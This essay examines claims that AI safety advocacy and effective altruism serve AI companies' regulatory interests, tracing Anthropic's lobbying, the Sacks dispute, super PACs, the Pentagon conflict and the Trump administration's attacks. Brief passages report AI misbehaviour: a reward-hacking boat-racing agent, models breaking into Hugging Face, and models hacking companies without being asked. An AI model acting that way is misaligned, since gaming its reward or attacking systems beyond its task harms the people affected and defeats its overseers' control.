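| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if companies below $500 million are exempt |
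|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $40 million | 50% | 0% |
| Challenger | $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Leader | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The leader would hardly notice the cost, and might welcome the law if it kept out a competitor that would have taken more than $20 million of its business. The exemption protects the startup, but the challenger, which the leader has most reason to fear, still pays twenty times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does.

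Licenses add delay. A startup with $60 million that spends $5 million a month can last a year. If it has to wait six months for a license, it will spend half its money before it sells anything, while the leading company can keep selling its older models.

Limits on open-weight models could help the leading companies even more, because free models compete with the access that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. If a law required developers to monitor users or shut a model down, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but one that had let anyone download the parameters could not.

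This argument is weak because compliance is a small part of the cost of competing. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, the rule that costs $20 million to follow adds only 2%, so the price of computing power keeps most small companies out even without the rule.

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Despite those rules, the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a bit too comforting, since opening a restaurant doesn't take a billion dollars. But Kahn is right that nearly all safety rules are easier for large companies to follow, and few people conclude from this that restaurants shouldn't have any.

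### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws closing liquor stores on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, applied the idea to AI in 2023. In his example of Prohibition, as Fortune (2023) describes it, devout Christians sincerely blamed alcohol for America's moral decline, and criminals stood to get rich from a ban.

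In AI, the Baptists are the people who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if rules kept competitors out. Andreessen argues in *Why AI will save the world* that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can, but that the government shouldn't protect them as a cartel.

This theory doesn't require anyone to conspire or lie. Bootleggers, who profit from a regulation, probably get more help from Baptists who sincerely believe in it than from ones who are pretending. But people also profit from the absence of almost any regulation, and Andreessen is one of those who profit when AI isn't regulated.

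His theory looked good in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the most obvious candidate for a bootlegger, asked the Senate to license powerful models. It looks worse now, because Altman turned against licensing within two years, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm both later funded the super PAC Leading the Future.

### Sacks against Clark

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark argues that people who look closely at AI find a real creature.

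Clark recalls a 2016 blog post he wrote with Dario Amodei about an AI they had trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. The AI learned to drive the boat in circles, hitting the same high-scoring barrel and setting the boat on fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks today's models have the same basic problem and have started to write parts of the software used to build their successors, and he says he is "deeply afraid".

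David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as quoted in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. His frustration had been building for months, according to Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

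Clark's speech is poor evidence of a plan to shut small companies out. A suspicious reader can point to his remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and to his advice that people have policy ideas ready when one comes. But he doesn't ask for licenses or limits on open-weight models. He wants the public to force companies to release data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems, and disclosure is among the cheapest kinds of regulation for a small company. He also tells his audience of AI insiders that they, like him, should spend less time pressing their own views and more time listening to groups such as unions and religious leaders.

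Anthropic gave its main reply a week later. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, makes three points about the charge:

- California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
- Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups, so it would make no sense to damage them.
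- It would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but thinks AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress.

The exemption is a little narrower than Amodei suggests. A smaller company that trains a model above SB 53's computation threshold still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, though there can't be many such companies. His point about customers applies to startups that build products with Claude, but not to startups that want to train a competitor to it.

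Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is also hard to believe. States were passing laws on deepfakes, hiring software and children's use of chatbots, mostly for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

Sacks could have made a better case from Anthropic's position on China. Amodei wants to stop China from buying advanced American chips, and many of the best free models that compete with Claude are Chinese. Controls that slow their development could be worth a lot to Anthropic. But Amodei says the company gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and senators with no stake in Anthropic want the same chip controls.

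Sacks and Amodei argued again in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker had said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei answered Baker in a post. According to Kahn's summary, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular dangers. Sacks then objected that a "DMV for AI" would leave American models waiting for approval while China raced ahead.

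By then, the government had used something like a licensing power against Anthropic, forcing the company's best models offline in June.

### Money, marriage and jobs

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then entirely a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, and he and another director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it cared more about this partnership than about what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

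The same page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

It is unclear what the grant changed. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* includes a debate over whether OpenAI could have lasted long enough without it to attract Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI had other rich backers, so it probably could have. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years but doesn't seem to have published one. That is a pity, because the grant was an early test of whether a funder could make an AI company safer from the inside.

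Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. He and Daniela Amodei are now married. Mathews and Goldman (2025) revealed in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he had joined the company that January, without an announcement, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing the dangers of its models.

The movement's donors also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Press reports say that Moskovitz moved his stake, worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. He would then not profit personally if Anthropic does well, but the causes he supports would still gain. Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold between early 2025 and May 2026, so the stake could now be worth several billion dollars. FTX invested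 $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers later sold shares to repay the exchange's customers.

People have moved between funders, government and companies too:

- Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the six-step argument about power-seeking AI, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he would help design Claude's character.
- Tarun Chhabra, one of the CSET alumni in Biden's White House, later joined Anthropic, as did Elizabeth Kelly of the US AI Safety Institute.
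- Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving for the OpenAI Foundation, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith.

Anthropic's leaders deny being effective altruists. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei as saying, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, said the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers he isn't a member.

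Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists evidence that makes Askell's description hard to accept. Askell, Clark and Dario Amodei have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

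The personal denials may be honest, since someone can give away 10% of their income without identifying as an effective altruist. Thirty people are a tiny part of Anthropic's staff, and the ties don't show that either the movement or the company directs the other.

### The week OpenAI fired Altman

The events of November 2023 would be very hard to explain if the movement were a front for AI companies. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business, and the company capped what investors and employees could earn. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) says managers also had a legal duty to put safety ahead of profit.

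On November 17, four of the six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts. They may have been loyal to Altman, but they were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

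People still disagree about how much safety had to do with Altman's firing. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that concerns about product safety were not the cause. Toner later said that Altman had misled the board several times, including about the company's safety processes.

Reuters reported that during the crisis the board asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge the two companies. He declined. Critics can reasonably ask whether the directors had a favorite among AI companies. But the simplest lesson is that the board had the legal authority to restrain OpenAI and still lost to the people who controlled the money and the talent.

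### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Companies that wanted to use safety rules against their competitors should have supported it. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all startups.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. It first asked for changes to the bill, including dropping a proposed state regulator and limiting lawsuits filed before any harm had happened. After Senator Wiener accepted many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* criticizes the company for also having joined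 TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill.

A company trying to keep out competitors would want a stricter bill, so weakening SB 1047 is evidence against regulatory capture, though it is still consistent with ordinary self-interest. A year later, The Decoder reports, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53. Complying with that law took Anthropic little extra effort because it already published a safety policy. Anthropic's leaked 2026 draft is also consistent with self-interest, because it would have made it very hard for the government to block a model.

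OpenAI's public and private positions have differed more. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system for AI, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken rules that would have applied to its own models.

This record suggests that vague warnings can be useful to AI companies even when strict rules aren't. Some critics who focus on AI's present harms argue that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. That argument has some merit for investors, but the warnings may have the opposite effect on voters. Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centers. Amodei answered that the real problem was a lack of trust, and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

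Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that the company warned investors in its filing that AI might end the world. The warning is weak evidence either way, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Too close to restrain them?

On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wanted "humanists" to take the lead. His essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that regularly publishes people who are very worried about catastrophe, so this is largely a dispute within that camp.

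Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving won't fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. Coefficient could also have turned her down because it thinks protests don't work or a pause is a bad idea, and it is hard to tell without its internal records. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

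Karnofsky's career is probably the best example of what worries these critics. He used to lead the largest funder of AI safety, and in February 2026 he led a revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics said the revision weakened an earlier promise to stop if safety measures fell behind. Karnofsky argued for steps that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. That could be sensible, since a careful company that falls behind its competitors has less influence, but shareholders would also welcome the argument.

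The revised policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company they review. Karnofsky himself pointed out that this is difficult because many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that would do the reviews. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from AI companies' staff.

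*Transformer* calculated that the 80% pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The Bull Moose Project appears to have taken its figure for pledged money from that calculation. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the same shares would make the pledges worth about $97 billion. If Congress passed a strict law and the share price then fell by 20%, charity would lose about $19 billion, nearly three times what Coefficient has given away since 2011. A nonprofit's director could notice that risk without anyone giving an order.

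Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze the Hugging Face breach, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient. So far, Coefficient's money has come mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it.

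Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes much further and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Yet some of the movement's groups have criticized the company, which they would be less likely to do if Torres were right. METR called Anthropic's 2026 risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and Encode's Nathan Calvin attacked the company's leaked bill within days. But both criticisms came before the listing, and most of the new money has yet to arrive.

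### Belief, self-interest or both

Statements that AI executives made before they had anything to sell help show whether their warnings are sincere. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei and Clark were publishing on badly behaved AI in 2016, four years before they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They therefore don't seem to have made up their fears for a lobbying campaign.

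Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he quit Anthropic in September 2026, two months before it vested, according to Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks effective altruists helped orchestrate the publicity, but he also considers Coxon's fear heartfelt. It is hard to see how Anthropic gained from having an employee accuse it of gambling with people's lives. AI companies also seem unlikely to gain from people who want to stop the whole industry. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence that same month, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*, and such a ban would leave no market for anyone to capture.

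For companies, the best test is whether they support rules that would burden them more than their competitors. Anthropic partly passes. It backed SB 53 when its rivals wouldn't, and in June 2026 it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But SB 53 put little burden on Anthropic, and a pause that stopped every company at once would leave it near the front. The original version of SB 1047 might have constrained Anthropic more, and the company asked for a weaker one.

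That record fits a mixture of belief and self-interest better than either one alone. Amodei can sincerely fear AI and believe that the world is safer if Anthropic leads, and still be wrong about the second because it suits him. Internal emails about why Anthropic chose particular provisions would be better evidence of its motives than speeches. So would its support for a binding law that its own lawyers expected to delay its next model but not a competitor's.

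## How did effective altruism become a target of the Trump administration?

David Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic in October 2025 was about the company and its lobbying. Within a year, the Pentagon and people around President Trump were attacking effective altruism by name. The main causes were Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and a wave of calls in September 2026 to slow AI development, which Trump wanted to speed up.

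### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, and he called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Sacks blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

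Those numbers match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index published earlier that year. In that survey, only 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch people thought AI did more good than harm, though nobody has accused effective altruists of spending $1 billion in either country. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, while the donors' spending on AI grew quickly.

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of groups that work on existential risk from AI. The map includes university labs and blogs as well as nonprofits. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the groups are "not a grassroots movement" but a "top down one".

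The map is weak evidence of a common plan, since groups can share a funder and a vocabulary without coordinating. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. That counts against Sacks's claim that the donors bought public opinion, because people would then mostly fear the dangers the donors paid to publicize.

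Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks.

### Rival super PACs

By then, both sides were also preparing to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025, went on to raise more than $140 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

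Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and giving money to friends in both parties. Leading the Future wanted much the same policy as Sacks, but Trump didn't create it, and White House officials complained in the fall of 2025 that one of its leaders had worked for Chuck Schumer.

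Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, started a rival network with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and controls on chip exports, and opposes preemption of state AI laws. One affiliated super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats, and another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

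Anthropic stipulated that its gift couldn't go toward elections. But if the gift pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI models, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Together with other outside money, this spending made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

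Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore punished an author of AI regulation without electing an opponent of it. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

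The networks didn't divide neatly over the bills in Congress, either. Leading the Future spent about $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act. Public First spent nearly $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, who later helped outline a bill that would let states go further.

Some of Leading the Future's spending was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny summarizes Sledge's finding that the group had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, told the Federal Election Commission that payments of this kind evaded disclosure rules.

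A month later another watchdog, the Midas Project, linked several fake social-media accounts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit offshoot. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as an AI critic and shared pro-China opinions and memes promoting violence. Sacks had accused the other side of paying for propaganda, but these accounts were closer to propaganda than anything on Weiss-Blatt's map. Build American AI said they weren't a "core part" of its strategy.

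### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was an unlikely company for the Pentagon to fall out with. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says he believes in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He also says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for work such as intelligence analysis.

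Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as a federal appeals court later described it. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept.

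Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei refused a day before the deadline, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". The department had offered new wording overnight, but Anthropic objected that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to another Fortune article.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He called the story "fake" and blamed "leftists in the media", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

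Even if neither side wanted these uses, they disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon thought the law should, and didn't want a supplier adding its own. Amodei thought the law allowed too much. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He also thought current models weren't reliable enough to choose targets on their own.

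Both positions are reasonable. A commander can't let a contractor decide mid-war which lawful operations its software will support. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", according to the German broadcaster DW. But a company can decide what it will sell, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor.

The Pentagon went much further than ending the contract. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The ruling also bars contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Officials had earlier threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Amodei called it "inherently contradictory" to treat the company as a danger and its product as essential.

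Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

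Neither of Anthropic's limits had much to do with effective altruism. People can object to mass surveillance, as many civil-liberties lawyers do, or want a human to approve airstrikes without being longtermists or worrying about extinction. Hegseth nevertheless linked the limits to the movement in late February, when he wrote on X that Anthropic had used effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to "strong-arm" the military. Forlini quotes the remark alongside the September attacks, but Hegseth made it while cutting the company off, more than six months before the Pentagon's "Americanism" post.

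### September 2026

Calls for a slowdown grew over the summer. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning. By mid-month Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Amodei in calling for slower development, according to Curi and Caputo.

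Effective altruism is a poor explanation for why Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported an AI slowdown. Two of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had links to the movement, so he had more reason than most people to dislike it. Musk runs a company that competes with Anthropic. Both men may have had commercial reasons to support a slowdown that applied to everyone.

Trump answered on September 14 at a summit held by the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and he called the idea "a hoax". On social media, he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reports.

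The Pentagon's post appeared at about the same time, on the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Michael, a former Uber executive, had been the public face of the fight with Anthropic. He also told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the posts as part of a broader effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

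That weekend Trump announced an "AI Force", modeled on the Space Force he created in his first term. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that the news surprised Trump's own advisers. Trump said the new body would "cherish" the technology and deal with its harms through existing criminal law. Sacks had left his White House post in March, although he still advised Trump, so officials began competing to lead the new body.

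Two weeks later it had become a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The name fits President Trump's view that the technology is valuable and that fears of superintelligence are a hoax.

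### The memo

In the week after the AI Force announcement, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, don't name its author but describe the person as a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The memo is therefore evidence of what people around Trump were reading, not a statement of government policy.

The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". It says the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and may soon put "machine minds" over Americans. It also brings up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. A section called "The Anthropic knot" names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and mentions that Daniela's husband used to lead a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

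Some of this is accurate, including the point about Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. The movement did fund much of the field of AI safety. The line about foreigners exaggerates a real disagreement. Effective altruists assume that a child in Congo matters as much as a child in Ohio, and "America First" means nearly the opposite.

Other claims in the memo are wrong or misleading. Oxford philosophers, not the Amodeis, founded the movement. Giving some weight to a shrimp's suffering doesn't mean valuing a shrimp above a family, and many effective altruists aren't longtermists. The memo also lists views on abortion, veganism and digital minds without directly connecting Dario Amodei to them.

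Anthropic has mostly responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and he has talked more about AI's benefits. These denials understate the company's ties to the movement, as the previous section explained.

Peter Singer gave a fuller defense in October, in the essay that Jamil posted. He pointed out that GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. He added that most people familiar with the movement support it. That may be true, but people who learn about effective altruism were probably inclined to like it already.

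The administration seems to have made Amodei its main target for political reasons. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also called for a slowdown, but people close to Trump told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil before the midterms. Months earlier, White House officials had advised Anthropic not to seek a meeting with the president because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird".

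### The case for building faster

The administration's policy argument is stronger than its memes and doesn't depend on effective altruists' views on shrimp welfare. The first part of the argument is that AI may give whichever country leads in it a military and economic advantage that others would struggle to overcome. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't, the dangerous systems would still be built, but the Chinese government would have more control over them. A joint slowdown would need a way to catch cheating, and inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a data center is computing.

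The second part is about growth. AI companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on data centers and power, and their shares account for much of the stock market's rise. Forlini reports that the administration fears a slowdown could cause a crash. A crash would hurt retirement savings and jobs well beyond Silicon Valley. Any benefits of AI in medicine or science would also arrive later, and people could die waiting for treatments.

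Finally, Trump argues that existing laws against fraud, hacking and other crimes apply whether or not the criminal uses AI. On this view, a new regulator would mostly slow down honest companies.

The argument about China is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone, but weaker against what advocates have proposed. Trump was rejecting an international slowdown, and the FRONTIER Act, which relies mainly on disclosure and audits, wouldn't stop anybody from training a model. The administration has also weakened its case by allowing Nvidia to seek approval to sell China better chips than Biden permitted. Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp want tighter controls on those chips, which makes them more hawkish than the administration on this issue.

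Growth is a good reason not to stop AI development suddenly, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. People who think AI could kill everyone would accept a crash to prevent that, so it is strange to hold a crash against them. Criminal law punishes people after the event, which is little use if an AI system acts without a human's instructions or the damage is too large to repair.

Trump's "hoax" remark conflicts less with his own record than it first appears to. The order he signed in June, which asked companies to let the government test their best models, was about hacking, while his September remarks were about machines taking over. He can believe in the first danger and not the second. He still needs to explain the summer's incidents, in which models hacked real companies without anyone asking them to attack those targets.

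### Was the slowdown campaign coordinated?

On October 29, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited, published the most detailed version of the charge against effective altruists. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown of AI. It says effective altruists used the Hugging Face breach, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

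Its first piece of evidence is how quickly two bills followed OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on July 21. Two days later, Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Both had received donations connected to Anthropic, which ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee and first among contributors to Obernolte's.

The FRONTIER Act's timing is explained by its drafting: Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft in early June and spent seven weeks revising it. Lieu moved quickly, but he had been worried about AI since at least early 2023, and his co-sponsor was a Republican. The donations don't prove much either. Companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings combine gifts from employees and company PACs, both of which are limited by law to fairly small amounts. Leading the Future,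 which is on the opposite side, also spent money to support Obernolte, so the article's reasoning would imply that he was working for both sides.

Wang also traces the ties between effective altruism and the people behind *Pacing the Frontier*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organizational support. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has used the effective altruism forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, an EA-linked grantmaker. Readers of the letter would have good reason to want to know about these ties.

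Other links are weak. The article mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley's time as a Longview director. The article also connects Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for arguing that people should be more optimistic about technology. Adler's views seem more likely to come from his earlier years doing safety work at OpenAI.

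The article shows that people connected to effective altruism helped organize the letter, which the letter's website partly disclosed. It also shows that a network of funded groups was ready to act when something went wrong. Nearly every successful lobby, from gun-control groups to the banking industry, prepares this way, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had openly recommended it a year earlier.

The article doesn't show premeditation in any stronger sense. Effective altruists didn't cause OpenAI's models to escape, and 1,300 employees had to decide to sign the letter. Much better evidence would be messages from before July 21 that planned how to use such an incident, instructions from a funder to the letter's organizers, or proof that the groups had agreed on the timing of Coxon's resignation.

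### Republicans who fear AI

Many of Trump's own supporters also distrust AI, which made the campaign against effective altruism awkward. Their distrust usually comes from religion, suspicion of Silicon Valley, or concern for workers and children.

Josh Hawley is the clearest example in Congress. A year before the Pentagon's post, he told a national conservative conference that "Americanism" couldn't coexist with the transhumanism he saw in the AI industry. The Pentagon later used the same word against people who wanted to restrain that industry. Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal, which would have required testing advanced models for loss of control, went further than most proposals that effective altruists had supported.

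Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has attacked AI companies on his *War Room* show for years. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and hundreds of scientists also signed. The institute, which appears on Weiss-Blatt's map, did reach the populist right in this case. But Bannon's objections to Silicon Valley are older than the statement, and they probably did not come from the Oxford philosophers associated with effective altruism.

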